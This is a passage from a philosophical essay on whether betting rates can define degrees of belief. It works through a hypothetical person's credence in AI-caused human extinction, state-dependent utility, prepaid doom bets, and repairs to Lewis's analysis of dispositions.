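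With bets on a horse race, having a random machine make the offers could meet such a requirement without much fantasy, but a random procedure doesn't work here. It could choose which people the visitor approaches, so that Ada would learn nothing from being one of them, but she would still learn that there are visitors. The effects might cancel out by luck. If she could not decide between the two sets of probabilities used above and weighted them equally, B would have a probability of 0.0065 whether E was true or false, and her rate would stay at 0.10, but a different weighting would change the rate.

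The defender can make the two probabilities equal by stipulation instead. But suppose Ada actually thinks visitors are more likely if humanity survives. There are many ways to imagine her without that opinion. We could have her think visitors equally likely whether or not humanity survives and leave her credence in E at 0.10, which would make her betting rate 0.10. We could also make the same change and raise her credence in E to 0.20, which would make her betting rate 0.20. To choose the right case, the defender has to mention Ada's credence in E, which is the same circularity as with uninformative offers on the horse. The requirement that a thermometer neither heat nor cool its surroundings avoids this problem, because we can state it without mentioning the Sun's temperature.

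Ada can use the device without believing in it. She takes each possibility that she now takes seriously and adds a bookie who will pay, leaving everything else the same, including whether humanity survives. She then works out how well a £100 bet on E at £10 would do in each possibility and weights the results by her present credences. The bet comes out fair, and she hasn't learned anything from a visitor. An interviewer could sensibly ask her to do this and would learn her credence from the price she named, but Ada has to use that credence as a weight to arrive at the price.

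## What a prize is worth if humanity is extinct

Suppose we grant the defender of the hypothetical-bet analysis everything she has asked for so far. The outside bookie is certain to pay, the elephant reserve is certain to receive Ada's winnings, and Ada learns nothing about E from either, so her credence that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 stays at 0.10. Her betting rate can still differ from 0.10, because £100 may be worth more or less to her after human extinction than otherwise. Economists call utility state-dependent when the value of a prize depends on which possibility comes true.

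### How value changes the rate

Let v1 be the value to Ada of an extra pound if E is true, and v0 its value if E is false. She buys a bet on E with price C and stake S, and all the money changes hands when the bet falls due. If E is true, she gains S − C pounds, each worth v1. If E is false, she loses C pounds, each worth v0. Writing P for her credence in E, the bet is fair when

> P × v1 × (S − C) = (1 − P) × v0 × C.

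Solving for her betting rate, q = C/S, gives

> q = P·v1 / (P·v1 + (1 − P)·v0).

Unless Ada is certain one way or the other, the rate equals her credence only if v1 = v0. Her betting odds are the odds corresponding to her credence, multiplied by v1/v0. For example, a credence of 0.10 corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. If a pound is worth ten times as much to her after extinction, she will bet at 10 to 9, which is a rate of 0.53.

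Any of these ratios could be reasonable. If Ada cares only about people, money is worth nothing to her once there are none, and v1/v0 is 0. She may care about elephants but think they would mostly thrive without farmers and poachers, so that extra feed would do little good, and the ratio might be 0.1. Or she may think that with every other donor dead, each pound would save far more animals than it does now, and the ratio might be 10. The middle column below shows how she would bet in each case, and the last column shows what her credence would have to be for her to bet at 0.10. (These numbers are invented, like the others in her example.)

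| v1/v0 | Betting rate if credence is 0.10 | Credence if betting rate is 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none possible |
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.011 |

The formula does not depend on how bad extinction would be. Ada can regard E as the worst thing that could happen and still bet at 0.10, as long as an extra pound would do as much good if E happened as if it didn't.

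The formula also implies that her rates for E and not-E add up to 1, whatever the ratio is. When an ordinary bookmaker took her money in advance, her rates were 0 and 0.90, so an observer could at least tell that something was wrong. With rates of 0.53 and 0.47, nobody could make a Dutch book against her, and an observer would have no reason to suspect that her credence was 0.10.

So "and be paid" has to mean "and be paid in something worth the same to her whether or not the proposition is true". Most bets on rain come close enough to meeting this condition that nobody needs to state it, but for E we have to stipulate it, because otherwise the analysis could give almost any number. Stating prizes in units of utility doesn't help much. A unit of utility is worth the same in every possibility by definition, but to pay Ada in such units the bookie would have to know how many pounds make up a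 unit after extinction and how many otherwise, which again requires the ratio v1/v0.

### Fake money

In Bradley and Leitgeb's Forgery case, the prize is worthless exactly when the bettor wins. A bookie tosses a fair coin and then offers Ada a bet that it landed heads. If it did, somebody has replaced her banknotes and the bookie's with excellent forgeries; otherwise the money is real. Ada knows this but cannot tell real notes from forged ones.

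Her credence in heads should stay at 0.5, since she would get the same offer however the coin had landed. But she should refuse to buy the bet at any price and be glad to sell it at any price, because the buyer either loses real money or wins worthless paper. Her betting rate is therefore 0, the value the formula gives when v1 is 0.

A bet on extinction has the same structure if money is worthless once everyone is dead, and is if anything simpler. In Ada's case the forgeries have to be good, because if she could recognise one she would know how the coin had landed, and her credence would change along with her price. In an extinction bet nothing has to be hidden from her, because E is still undecided when she bets.

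A defender might rightly object that someone who wins forged notes hasn't been paid, whereas the outside bookie pays in real pounds. But real pounds are no better as a prize than forged ones if they can't buy anything Ada wants.

In a companion case, Hallucination, the prize is only partly spoiled. If the coin lands tails, the bettor gets two real offers of a bet on heads, one after the other. If it lands heads, she gets one real offer and hallucinates another, and she can't tell which is which. Any offer she seems to be getting is therefore a real one on tails with probability 1/2, a real one on heads with probability 1/4 and a hallucination with probability 1/4. At even odds, a bet of £10 has an expected value of

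> (1/4 × £10) − (1/2 × £10) = −£2.50,

although her credence in heads is still 0.5. The fair rate is 1/3. The formula gives this too, if we set v1/v0 at 1/2 because half of the winning bets are imaginary.

Bradley and Leitgeb attribute the problem to a correlation between the size of the bet and its outcome. In Forgery, Ada in effect bets a lot if she is wrong and nothing if she is right. They therefore exclude cases in which the bettor doesn't notice such a correlation from the rule that people should bet in line with their credences. They describe these cases as very peculiar, since the bettor must get an offer that depends on the result without learning the result from it. But the value of a prize can be correlated with the outcome in much more ordinary ways, and it nearly always is when the outcome is a catastrophe.

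### Mr Smith's wife

In *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987), the economist Robert Aumann raised a similar difficulty for Savage's 1954 theory, which had become the standard account of how to derive a person's probabilities from his preferences. Jacques Drèze later published their correspondence. Aumann's example concerned a man whose wife is gravely ill, and *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) develops it in detail.

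Mrs Smith needs an operation that will either kill her or cure her. Her husband is a surgeon, and she wants to know what he thinks of her chances, so a decision theorist offers him bets on the outcome. Suppose he thinks success and failure equally likely. If her death would devastate him so much that money would mean nothing to him, he will never bet on it, and the theorist will conclude that he is certain she will live. If he would instead enjoy everything half as much after her death, the formula puts his betting rate for her death at 1/3 rather than 1/2. The theorist will think him more hopeful than he is, and his wife may agree to the operation as a result.

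Baccelli points out that Mr Smith satisfies all of Savage's axioms in both versions. The axioms are meant to guarantee that a person's preferences determine his probabilities, so the theorist cannot detect her mistake from his choices.

Other reactions do affect which bets a person prefers. Suppose widowhood would make Mr Smith cautious, so that £x would be worth x to him if his wife lived but only √x if she died. He can bet either that she will die, which he thinks has a probability of 0.5, or that she will live and ticket number one will be drawn from five, which he thinks has a probability of 0.1. For a prize of £100, the bets are worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he prefers the second. For a prize of £9, they are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, so he prefers the first. If we infer from his bets which event he thinks more likely, our answer will therefore depend on the size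 of the prize.

Baccelli also imagines a Mr Smith who, if his wife died, would turn to prayer and meditation and would rather not have the money. His bets would then suggest that he thinks her death is less likely than something impossible. Ada would be in the same position if she expected her winnings to go to the AI that had killed everybody.

The devastated husband most resembles Ada as most people would imagine her. Savage called an event null for someone who doesn't care what he would receive if it happened, and his theory gives every such event a probability of zero. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, distinguish two reasons for not caring. A person may be sure that the event won't happen, or she may think that all prizes would be worth the same to her if it did. Someone who dismisses the idea of AI killing everyone and someone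 who seriously worries about it may therefore both refuse to pay a penny for a bet on E.

### Different credences behind the same bets

The general problem is that a person's bets depend on probability multiplied by value, and many pairs of numbers have the same product. If we multiply her credence in each possibility by a positive number chosen for that possibility, divide the value of every prize in that possibility by the same number, and rescale the new credences so that they add up to 1, the new credences and values fit all her bets exactly as well as the old ones. According to Baccelli, the economist Edi Karni has often made this observation, and Eriksson and Hájek, who invented the Zen monk, use a similar rescaling.

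Suppose three women all bet on E at 0.10. The first has a credence of 0.10 and values a pound equally whether or not E is true. The second has a credence of 0.50 but thinks a pound would be worth a ninth as much after extinction. The third has a credence of 0.01 and thinks it would be worth eleven times as much. If we weight E and not-E by credence times the value of a pound, the ratio is 1 to 9 for all three. They would therefore accept and refuse exactly the same bets on E, at any stake, even though their credences in human extinction range from 0.01 to 0.50.

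Baccelli concludes that, without an assumption about how values vary, the most we can learn from someone's willingness to bet on an event is that her credence in it isn't zero.

The obvious reply is that we should prefer the simplest description, on which a pound is always worth the same. But other prizes have just as good a claim to be the fixed standard. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made this point in 1990 with foreign currencies, and a smaller version of their example is enough here. Suppose that tomorrow a pound will buy either two dollars or one, and that Ada bets at a rate of 1/2, in pounds, on its buying two. If pounds have a constant value for her, her credence is 1/2. Now let her bet on the same thing in dollars. A dollar will be worth half a pound if she wins and a whole pound if she loses, so her rate is

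> (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3.

If we assume instead that dollars have a constant value for her, her credence is 1/3. The two assumptions are equally simple, and her behaviour fits both.

In this case we can reasonably choose pounds, because Ada shops in Britain and pounds are therefore the steadier measure of what she wants money for. Similar knowledge helps with Mr Smith, whose wife can probably guess how he would feel without her. It is much harder to get for a world without people, because nobody has ever bought anything in one.

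Someone who only wants to measure credence can look for other evidence when values vary. But if a credence just is a betting rate, the three women must have the same credence in E, because they have the same rate. A defender of this analysis can deny that only by appealing to a difference in how the women value money. To say how large that difference is, the defender has to separate value from credence without relying on the women's bets on E.

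### Ramsey's neutral propositions

Ramsey saw part of this problem in 1926. He noticed that people often care whether the proposition they are betting on is true, apart from the bet itself. He called a proposition "ethically neutral" for someone if she values equally any two possible worlds that differ only in whether it is true. The proposition that a certain coin will land heads is normally ethically neutral, but the proposition that AI will cause human extinction is far from neutral.

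He used neutral propositions to get his measurements started. Suppose that Ada would rather have a holiday than a bicycle, and the coin is neutral for her. If she is indifferent between "a holiday on heads, a bicycle on tails" and "a bicycle on heads, a holiday on tails", then her credence in heads must be 1/2, since otherwise she would want the holiday attached to the likelier side. With such a coin Ramsey could compare the gaps between the values of different outcomes, and so construct a scale of utility. He could then turn to propositions that are not neutral. If someone is indifferent between an outcome α for certain and a gamble that gives β if A is true and γ if A is false, her credence in A is

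> P(A) = (α − γ) / (β − γ),

where the letters stand for the utilities of the outcomes.

Ramsey's outcomes are whole possible worlds, so for E, β would have to be a complete world in which humanity is extinct, with its utility already on the scale. Adding £100 to that world and adding £100 to a flourishing one are then different changes, and Ada need not value them equally. Baccelli thinks this only appears to solve the problem. Either the theory does not allow the same prize to occur both with E and without it, in which case it can't express the problem, or it does, and the problem returns.

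A proposition also need not be ethically neutral for bets on it to reveal credence. Rain is not ethically neutral for someone who has planned a picnic, but her bets on rain still match her credence if a pound is worth as much to her in wet weather as in dry. Extinction is a bad subject for bets because it would change what money is worth, not because people dread it. People can bet quite informatively on many things they dread, such as their team's relegation.

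### Asking about imaginary probabilities

If Ada's bets on E don't separate her credence from her values, we could instead ask what she would prefer if the possibilities had probabilities that we stipulate. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983) propose this method in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, and they require that a person's hypothetical preferences be consistent with her actual ones.

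Suppose we ask Ada to imagine that the probability of E is exactly 1/2, and to choose between £100 for the elephants if E is true and £10 for them if E is false. If she is indifferent, a pound must be worth a tenth as much to her after extinction, because the imagined probabilities are equal and cancel out. Her actual betting rate is 0.011, or odds of about 1 to 90. Dividing those odds by 0.1 gives odds of 1 to 9, or a credence of 0.10, which is the right answer.

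The method requires Ada to imagine a different probability without changing her values. This is not easy, since she might feel differently about elephants in a world on the brink of extinction. According to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000), the 1983 system also depends on an arbitrary choice of the imagined probability, so it does not guarantee that a person has a unique credence, while an alternative system that Karni and Schmeidler originated does.

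Karni and Schmeidler's 1980 version relies on a broader set of comparisons. They describe a football fan who can watch a match in an open stadium or at home on television, and who knows before hearing the weather forecast how likely rain would have to be to keep him at home. He must also be able to compare being in the stadium in the rain with being at home in the sunshine. They admit it is hard to imagine anyone facing that choice, but they think people reveal such preferences whenever their own actions change a probability. For example, a traveller who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land changes her own chance of dying.

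Most people can do nothing comparable about E, so these preferences would have to remain hypothetical for them. Baccelli argues that this is unavoidable, because any complete solution to the problem of state-dependent utility has to use preferences that do not show up in choices. That is a major concession for an economist who wants to infer everything from behaviour. A defender of hypothetical bets already accepts preferences that nobody acts on, but she would still have to give up the idea that the odds a person would accept on a proposition are enough to determine that person's credence in it.

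Karni and Schmeidler's theorem guarantees a unique probability only if, in every possibility, the person prefers some prizes to others. If nothing Ada could win would matter to her after extinction, she doesn't meet this condition, and the method leaves her credence in E undetermined.

### Being paid before the catastrophe

A prepaid bet avoids prizes after extinction altogether. The person who expects catastrophe receives a sum L now and repays a larger sum R later if the catastrophe has not come. If it has, she owes nothing. She breaks even when L equals the repayment she expects to make:

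> L = (1 − P) × R, and so P = 1 − L/R.

If Ada must repay £100 on 1 January 2101 provided that E is false, she is in effect selling a bet on survival. She should want £90 for it today, which puts her credence in E at 1 − 90/100 = 0.10. Nobody has to imagine an afterlife or an alien, and v1 no longer appears in the calculation.

What has replaced it is a comparison between a pound today and a pound in 2101. If an extra pound is worth vn to her now, and v0 later if humanity survives, the break-even condition becomes

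> P = 1 − (vn/v0) × (L/R).

So a prepaid bet still needs a stipulation about value, but a much more familiar one. People compare money now with money later whenever they save or borrow, and we can often find out how they weigh the two.

Over long periods, the inferred credence is sensitive to the assumed interest rate, as Ada's own bet shows. Suppose that she and her heirs could earn a safe 2 per cent a year above inflation, and that the bet runs for 75 years. £90 would grow to about £397, so the fair repayment is about £442 rather than £100. An interviewer who knew the right interest rate could recover her credence of 0.10, but nobody knows the return on savings over the rest of the century to within a tenth of a percentage point. An interviewer who assumed 1.9 per cent would get 0.16, and one who assumed 2.1 per cent would get 0.03.

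### Two bets on the end of the world

People have made prepaid bets over shorter periods. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI is likely to kill everyone. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. Vasco Grilo and Greg Colbourn made a similar bet in 2024. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses. Neither bet is due yet.

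In both cases, L/R is 1/2, so the simple formula gives a credence of 0.5. At best this is a bound, because each side should expect to gain. The credence in the catastrophe should be at least 0.5 for the person who takes the money and at most 0.5 for the person who hands it over.

Interest changes these limits considerably. If money can earn a real return of r a year for t years, the formula becomes

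> P = 1 − L(1 + r)^t / R.

Grilo assumed a return of 5 per cent over about 3.67 years, which turns 1 into 1.20 and lowers the limit from 0.5 to 0.40. Caplan's bet runs for 13 years, so the limit is 0.35 at a 2 per cent return and 0.06 at 5 per cent. Someone who expected a 5 per cent return could therefore have taken Yudkowsky's side while thinking that humanity was very likely to survive.

The borrower may also have other sources of credit. A bank can't collect after the end of the world either, so anyone who expects it can take out a loan. Colbourn's terms, which double the debt in 3.67 years, amount to a real interest rate of about 21 per cent a year. However confident he was of disaster, he would have done better to borrow at a lower rate if he could, as several people told him. He replied that banks would not lend to him because his income was small and irregular. Caplan's terms amount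 to only about 5.5 per cent a year, which is not unusual for a loan.

The lender has to consider the risk of default. If d is the probability that a surviving borrower fails to repay, the lender breaks even at

> P = 1 − L(1 + r)^t / ((1 − d)R).

Grilo expected to receive about 90 per cent of what he was owed. Setting d at 0.1 lowers his limit from 0.40 to 0.34. He put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year, far below that limit, but we could have inferred from his side of the bet at most that his credence was below about a third.

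Security for the loan would reduce this risk, but it can also make the bet pointless. If Colbourn had to lock away €20,000 to receive €10,000, he would have less to spend before the catastrophe than if he had never made the bet. Pledging a house would be better, since he could go on living in it or renting it out, but he was told that such a contract might not be enforceable. He and Grilo relied on his reputation instead. A borrower who didn't intend to repay would take the money whatever he believed about AI.

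The odds Colbourn accepted are weak evidence of his credence in extinction, because he had other reasons to take the bet. According to Grilo, Colbourn's median date for extinction was slightly later than the end of the bet, so his credence was a little under 0.5 and the simple formula implies a small expected loss. But he thought that money for PauseAI in 2024 would do more than twice as much good as the same money at the end of 2027. If we put vn/v0 at 2, his break-even credence is 1 − (2 × 1/2) = 0, and he should have taken the bet even if he was certain that everyone would survive. He was also willing to accept worse terms to show publicly how seriously he took the danger. And he hoped that the money would make extinction less likely, so the bet was meant to affect its own outcome, like Ada's bet on falling asleep.

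Another way to bring the payment forward is to bet on something connected with extinction, such as whether governments will agree to halt the most dangerous AI research. Here too the value of money distorts the odds. Suppose Ada's credence in such a halt is 0.30, and she thinks the probability of E is 0.02 if it happens and about 0.134 if it doesn't, which averages out at 0.10. She is saving the money for a distant future, so it will be worth nothing to her if E is true. Only the possibilities in which humanity survives then count, and her betting rate for the halt is

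> (0.30 × 0.98) / 0.90 ≈ 0.33.

She will pay slightly more than her credence warrants, because a halt makes it more likely that she will have some use for her winnings. To infer her credence in E from the extra 3p in the pound, we would need to know how likely she thinks a halt is and how much she thinks it would reduce the danger.

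## Attempts to repair the analysis

A prepaid bet changes the contract but not the conditional. Philosophers have also tried to repair the conditional or rely on it less. We can test their attempts on two of Ada's credences, which are invented, as before. She has a credence of 0.10 in E, the proposition that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and 0.95 in the no-offer proposition, that nobody will ever offer her a bet on the no-offer proposition itself.

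### Holding the basis fixed

In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis replaced the simple conditional analysis of dispositions with a more complicated one. He assumed that every disposition has a causal basis, which is a property that would join with the trigger to cause the response. For a fragile glass, this is presumably something about how its molecules hold together. A finkish disposition has a basis that the trigger would remove, so Lewis supposes that the trigger occurs and the basis stays. Leaving out some details, his analysis is:

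> A thing is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if C held and the thing kept B for long enough, C and B would together cause it to do M.

We may add to the "if" part of a conditional, as we did with the match in a room without oxygen, as long as we remember that the longer supposition takes us to more distant worlds. So we may suppose that the glass keeps B, even though striking it would in fact remove B.

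Applied to credence, the reformed analysis becomes:

> P(A) = q if and only if the person has some intrinsic property B such that, if she could bet on A and be paid, and she kept B for long enough, B and the opportunity to bet would together cause her to bet on A at rate q.

This version helps with the case of the hypnotist, who would change Ada's credence of 0.80 in rain if anyone offered her a bet on it. Some state of her brain underlies her confidence, and if she stayed in that state when offered the bet, she would bet at 0.80. We don't have to identify the state or describe it as a credence, because Lewis requires only that such a state exist.

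Lewis noticed that his analysis allows a thing to have opposite dispositions at the same time. A glass might have one property that would make it break if struck, and another that would remove the first and keep the glass whole. It would then be disposed to break when struck and also disposed not to, which Lewis considered surprising but unobjectionable. The same result is a serious problem for an analysis of credence. Ada has a brain state that would lead her to bet on the no-offer proposition at 0.95 if she somehow kept it after hearing an offer. She also has the ability to see what an offer implies, and a wish not to lose money. She would keep both after hearing an offer, and together with the offer they would cause her to bet at 0. The reformed analysis therefore gives her two credences in one proposition, 0.95 and 0.

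A defender could say that Ada's credence is the disposition that the offer would remove, but an offer can remove more than one disposition. Suppose an outside bookie's arrival would both change Ada's mind about E and frighten her, and that she bets differently when frightened. She would bet at one rate if she kept her old opinion, and at another if she changed her mind but stayed calm. To choose between these rates, the defender has to say which state underlies Ada's credence in E, and this uses the notion of credence that the analysis was meant to explain. The defender could instead identify the state by its other causes and effects, such as the evidence that produced it and the precautions it leads Ada to take, but bets would then be a small part of a much longer account.

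The defender also cannot hold everything about Ada fixed. Lewis pointed out that a glass whose intrinsic properties all stayed the same when it was struck would not bend or vibrate, and so would not break. Similarly, if nothing changed in Ada's brain, she would not hear the offer or name a price.

### The dispute over masks

Keeping the basis fixed does not solve the problem of masks. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a glass protected by packing keeps its molecular structure when struck and still doesn't break. Bird concluded in 1998 that Lewis's analysis fails, and he adds in his abstract, reproduced on PhilArchive, that repairs are "of no avail".

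Lewis suspected that the disagreement was only about how to describe such cases. We can say either that a poison is disposed to kill and an antidote masks this disposition, or that the poison is disposed to kill when swallowed without its antidote. Similarly, Lars Gundersen accused Bird of equivocating over whether the conditions include the antidote.

The choice matters more for credence, because one description of the betting conditions has to apply to everyone. Perhaps the puritan, who thinks it is 80 per cent likely to rain but will not gamble, is disposed to bet at 0.80 when he has no scruples about gambling, and the football team's owner is disposed to bet at 0.30 when he feels no loyalty to the team. A list of such conditions would have to cover every motive that could affect a price.

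Busck Gundersen (2017), in *Lewis's revised conditional analysis revisited*, examined several defences against masks and mimickers and concluded that none saves Lewis's analysis, because some fail and the others threaten to make his amendments redundant. Redundancy could arise because, if we may specify that someone strikes the glass when it has no packing, we may also specify that no sorcerer is nearby, and then we don't need to suppose that the glass keeps its basis.

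Schlosser (2018), in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, looks for a single supposition that excludes both finks and masks. He supposes that the trigger, the basis and the response are independent of each other, except that the trigger and the basis would directly produce the response. (The basis may disappear in the process, as it does when a glass breaks.) In the closest worlds where this holds, the sorcerer neither toughens the glass nor covers it with a protective coating. For credence, the idea gives:

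> P(A) = q if and only if the person has some intrinsic property that would make her bet on A at rate q if she could bet on A and be paid, and if the chance to bet affected her betting only by working directly with that property.

This handles the hypnotist, and arguably the puritan too, since it requires that the chance to bet not stir up his scruples. But it doesn't help with Ada's bet on being asleep by midnight. Her credence is 0.90, but she will pay only 60p for a £1 bet because she thinks that betting would keep her awake. Her original credence is still there and working normally, but her price comes from another credence, about what would happen if she bet. Schlosser's condition also doesn't correct for changes in the value of the prize. If a pound would be worth ten times as much to Ada after human extinction, she will bet on E at 0.53, even though her credence of 0.10 is working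 normally.

Hájek raises a different objection to both the simple analysis and Lewis's. If a fragile glass has a 10 per cent chance of surviving a blow, he thinks it is false that the glass would break if struck, even with no sorcerer or packing around. The prices people name also vary by chance. If Ada would probably say £10 but might say £11, then on this view there is no price that she would name, and none of these biconditionals gives her a credence. Allowing a range of prices would deal with small variations.

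### "Unless something stopped her"

A simpler repair excludes every kind of interference at once:

> P(A) = q if and only if the person's betting rate for A would be q if she could bet on A and be paid and nothing interfered.

Whether this is an improvement depends on what "nothing interfered" means. If it means that nothing makes her bet at a rate other than q, the right-hand side is true of every number. Ada would bet on E at 0.37 if nothing made her bet at a different rate, and the same holds for 0.92. If it means instead that nothing makes her betting rate differ from her credence, the right-hand side is true only of 0.10, but the analysis has become the claim that her rate would match her credence if it matched her credence. Martin gave a similar warning about adding "other things being equal" to the simple conditional analysis. Lewis reports him as saying that when we spell out which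 other things must be equal, they turn out to include the thing's dispositions.

Schlosser argues that his condition escapes this complaint because it specifies which cases to exclude. He is right, so not every restriction is trivial. But his condition still gives the wrong credence in the cases of sleep and devalued prizes, and adding "and nothing else interferes" would make it trivial.

A third possibility is to take "nothing interfered" to mean that conditions are normal. Busck Gundersen thinks that the only promising way to say what is normal, without saying either too little or too much, is to look at how people actually use the concept. People have a rough practice of discounting bets on horses and the weather if the bettor was drunk, had a tip or wanted to please a relative. But nobody has any practice of assessing bets with a visitor from another planet, so there is no fact about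 which of his offers would be normal. The proposal therefore doesn't help with E, the case where the analysis most needs help.

Another difficulty Busck Gundersen mentions is that the arrival of normal conditions might itself change a disposition. To adapt the no-offer proposition, suppose Ada is very confident of "I will never have a chance to bet on this in normal conditions". If she had such a chance and recognised it, she would be certain that the proposition was false.

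### A bettor in another world

Sebastian Enqvist's proposal, as Rabinowicz and Eriksson report it, separates the bettor from the world she bets on. Ada has an alter ego in another possible world who is exactly like her up to the time in question. The alter ego bets on what happens in Ada's world, as if Ada could take time out from reality:

> P(A) = q if and only if the person's alter ego would bet at rate q on A's being true in the person's own world.

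This prevents bets from affecting their own results. The alter ego may lie awake worrying about her money, but Ada will sleep as well as she would have anyway. The alter ego has no reason to walk to work to win, because the bet is on whether Ada walks. The proposal also helps with the proposition that no one will ever offer Ada a bet. An offer to the alter ego doesn't make that proposition false, so the alter ego can still bet on it at 0.95.

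It also looks promising for E. If AI kills everyone in Ada's world, the alter ego may still be alive in her own world and able to collect and spend her winnings. This would solve both the problem of collecting and the problem of what the money is worth.

However, the two worlds have had the same history so far, so they face the same dangers. Suppose the alter ego thinks that if AI kills everyone in Ada's world, there is a 90 per cent chance that it will do so in her own as well. She gives extinction a probability of 0.10 in each world. The probability that Ada's world is destroyed while hers survives is then 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. If we now stipulate that she will be there to collect, and she knows it, her credence that AI will kill everyone in Ada's world becomes

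> 0.01 / 0.90 ≈ 0.011.

We get the 0.10 we wanted only if we suppose that she thinks the fate of her own world is no evidence about the fate of Ada's, which is odd given how alike they are.

Rabinowicz and Eriksson make the more general criticism that the proposal does not remove the information an offer carries. If a bookie in the alter ego's world knows which horse won in Ada's world, that bookie's offer is as suspicious as one from a bookie at the local racecourse.

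The philosopher Michael Smith made a similar repair in ethics. Some theories hold that a person ought to do whatever a fully rational version of her would do. Smith considered a squash player who has just lost and is so angry that he may hit his opponent with his racket if he goes near him. A fully rational version of the player would not be angry and would walk over to shake hands, but the angry player should leave the court. Smith therefore proposed asking what the fully rational self would advise the actual self to do. The defender of Rawls made the same change when she asked what a well-informed visitor to Lisbon would want for her lost self.

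We could similarly ask what odds Ada, if she had the chance to bet, would advise her actual self to regard as fair. This avoids confusing the adviser's situation with Ada's. But Smith's adviser is useful because she knows more and reasons better than the person she advises, while an adviser on Ada's credence must have exactly Ada's opinions. If the adviser has met the outside bookie and lowered her credence in E to 0.03, she should recommend 0.03. We could ask her to use only Ada's evidence, but she might weigh it better than Ada does, and we would then learn what Ada ought to believe instead of what she does believe. To prevent this, we would have to tell the adviser to stick to Ada's credence.

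### Judging that odds are fair

Howson and Urbach's approach dispenses with other worlds, bookies and payment. It gives the biconditional:

> P(A) = q if and only if the person judges that q is the fair betting rate for A.

Because nobody offers Ada a bet, she gets no news that would change her mind. She can judge that odds of 9 to 1 against E are fair, and that odds of 19 to 1 on are fair for the no-offer proposition. The puritan who would never accept the odds and the monk who wants nothing can also judge them fair. What money is worth after extinction doesn't matter either, provided that Ada judges fairness in pounds and not by what the pounds would do for her.

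Ada may still judge these odds fair only because her credence is 0.10, so the earlier difficulty remains. If "fair" instead refers to something more objective, such as the odds the evidence supports, her judgement can differ from her credence. She might accept that experts have found the fair odds on E, yet be unable to stop feeling much more pessimistic about the future.

A judgement that odds are fair is also a kind of belief, and Ada may hold it with more or less confidence. If she is only 70 per cent sure that nine to one is fair, we have explained one degree of belief in terms of another. Moreover, a child who knows nothing about odds can be fairly sure that her mother is in the kitchen.

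David Christensen's version avoids most of these objections because it isn't an analysis. He holds that a credence "sanctions" certain odds as fair, meaning that it justifies a person in regarding them as fair, whether or not she ever considers the matter. He begins with simple agents who care only about money, and in proportion to the amount, so that nothing else affects how they should value a bet. This notion of sanctioning is enough for a Dutch book argument, since credences that sanction a set of bets with a guaranteed loss seem defective even if nobody ever makes the bets. But Christensen is describing what a credence of 0.10 justifies, and he takes for granted that Ada has that credence.

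### The bet and the lottery ticket

Instead of asking for a price, we could offer Ada a choice between two free tickets. One pays £100 if E is true. The other pays £100 if a machine draws one of k chosen numbers from 1 to 100. Decision analysts often measure opinions in this way, sometimes with a wheel in place of the numbers. The biconditional is:

P(A) = k/100 if and only if the person would be indifferent between a prize if A is true and the same prize if the machine draws one of k numbers out of 100, if she could choose between them.

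We can find a suitable machine without knowing Ada's credences, as long as she doesn't care which numbers are on her ticket. Both tickets carry the same prize, so it doesn't matter if a second £100 is worth less to her than the first. She also has nothing to lose. The woman with a mild distaste for gambling, who would buy a £1 bet on rain only below 70p and sell it only above 90p, should dislike both tickets equally. She will be indifferent when k is 80, which shows that her opinion was precise all along.

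The puritan will still refuse both tickets. The team's owner will still prefer a ticket with his team's name on it, and Ada will still lie awake if she holds a ticket that pays out if she is asleep. The monk is indifferent for every value of k, so the analysis implies that he has every credence from 0 to 1.

We also learn no more from Ada's choices about E than we did from her prices. Suppose that £1 is worth one unit to her if humanity survives and ten units if it doesn't. The ticket on E is worth 0.10 × 1,000 = 100 units. A ticket with all 100 numbers would pay in either case, so it would be worth (0.10 × 1,000) + (0.90 × 100) = 190 units. She is therefore indifferent when k/100 is 100/190, or about 0.53, which was also her betting rate. The two tickets have the same prize, but she could win the machine's prize whether or not humanity survives, and she can win the prize on E only if it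 doesn't.

The outside bookie also has to run both lotteries, since somebody must pay out after extinction. If his existence would lower Ada's credence in E to 0.03, she will be indifferent when k is 3.

### Saying less

Crispin Wright's provisional biconditionals avoid the conditional fallacy by making a more modest claim. Mark Johnston imagined a shy chameleon that is green in the dark but would turn red as soon as anyone put on a light to look at it. If being red is a matter of how a thing would look in good light, the chameleon in the dark is red. Wright's form of words avoids this result. If someone is looking at the chameleon in good light, then it is red if and only if it looks red. About chameleons in the dark, the principle is silent. The version for credence is:

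> If a person can bet on A and be paid, then P(A) = q if and only if her betting rate for A is q.

The "if" now comes first and applies to both sides of the biconditional, so we compare Ada's betting rate with the credence she has when she can bet, not with the one she had before. Once someone has offered her a bet on the no-offer proposition, her credence and her rate are both 0. If nobody has, her credence is 0.95 and the biconditional does not apply.

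The biconditional is still false of the puritan and the team's owner, who can bet and be paid but whose betting rates don't match their credences, so it needs extra conditions. Wright required such conditions to have real content, and would not accept "whatever it takes" to make the two sides agree. Even with the right conditions, the biconditional doesn't determine Ada's credence in E, because neither she nor anyone else can bet on E and be paid. A theory that stopped here therefore wouldn't cover anyone's credence in human extinction.

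We can get more from the provisional biconditional by adding the premise that a chance to bet would leave the person's credence unchanged, which is the condition for avoiding the conditional fallacy. Together they imply that Ada's credence in rain is the rate at which she would bet on it. But the premise fails for the no-offer proposition, and probably for E with an outside bookie. It is also a premise about her credence, so we can't use it to say what a credence consists in.

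### Measuring credence

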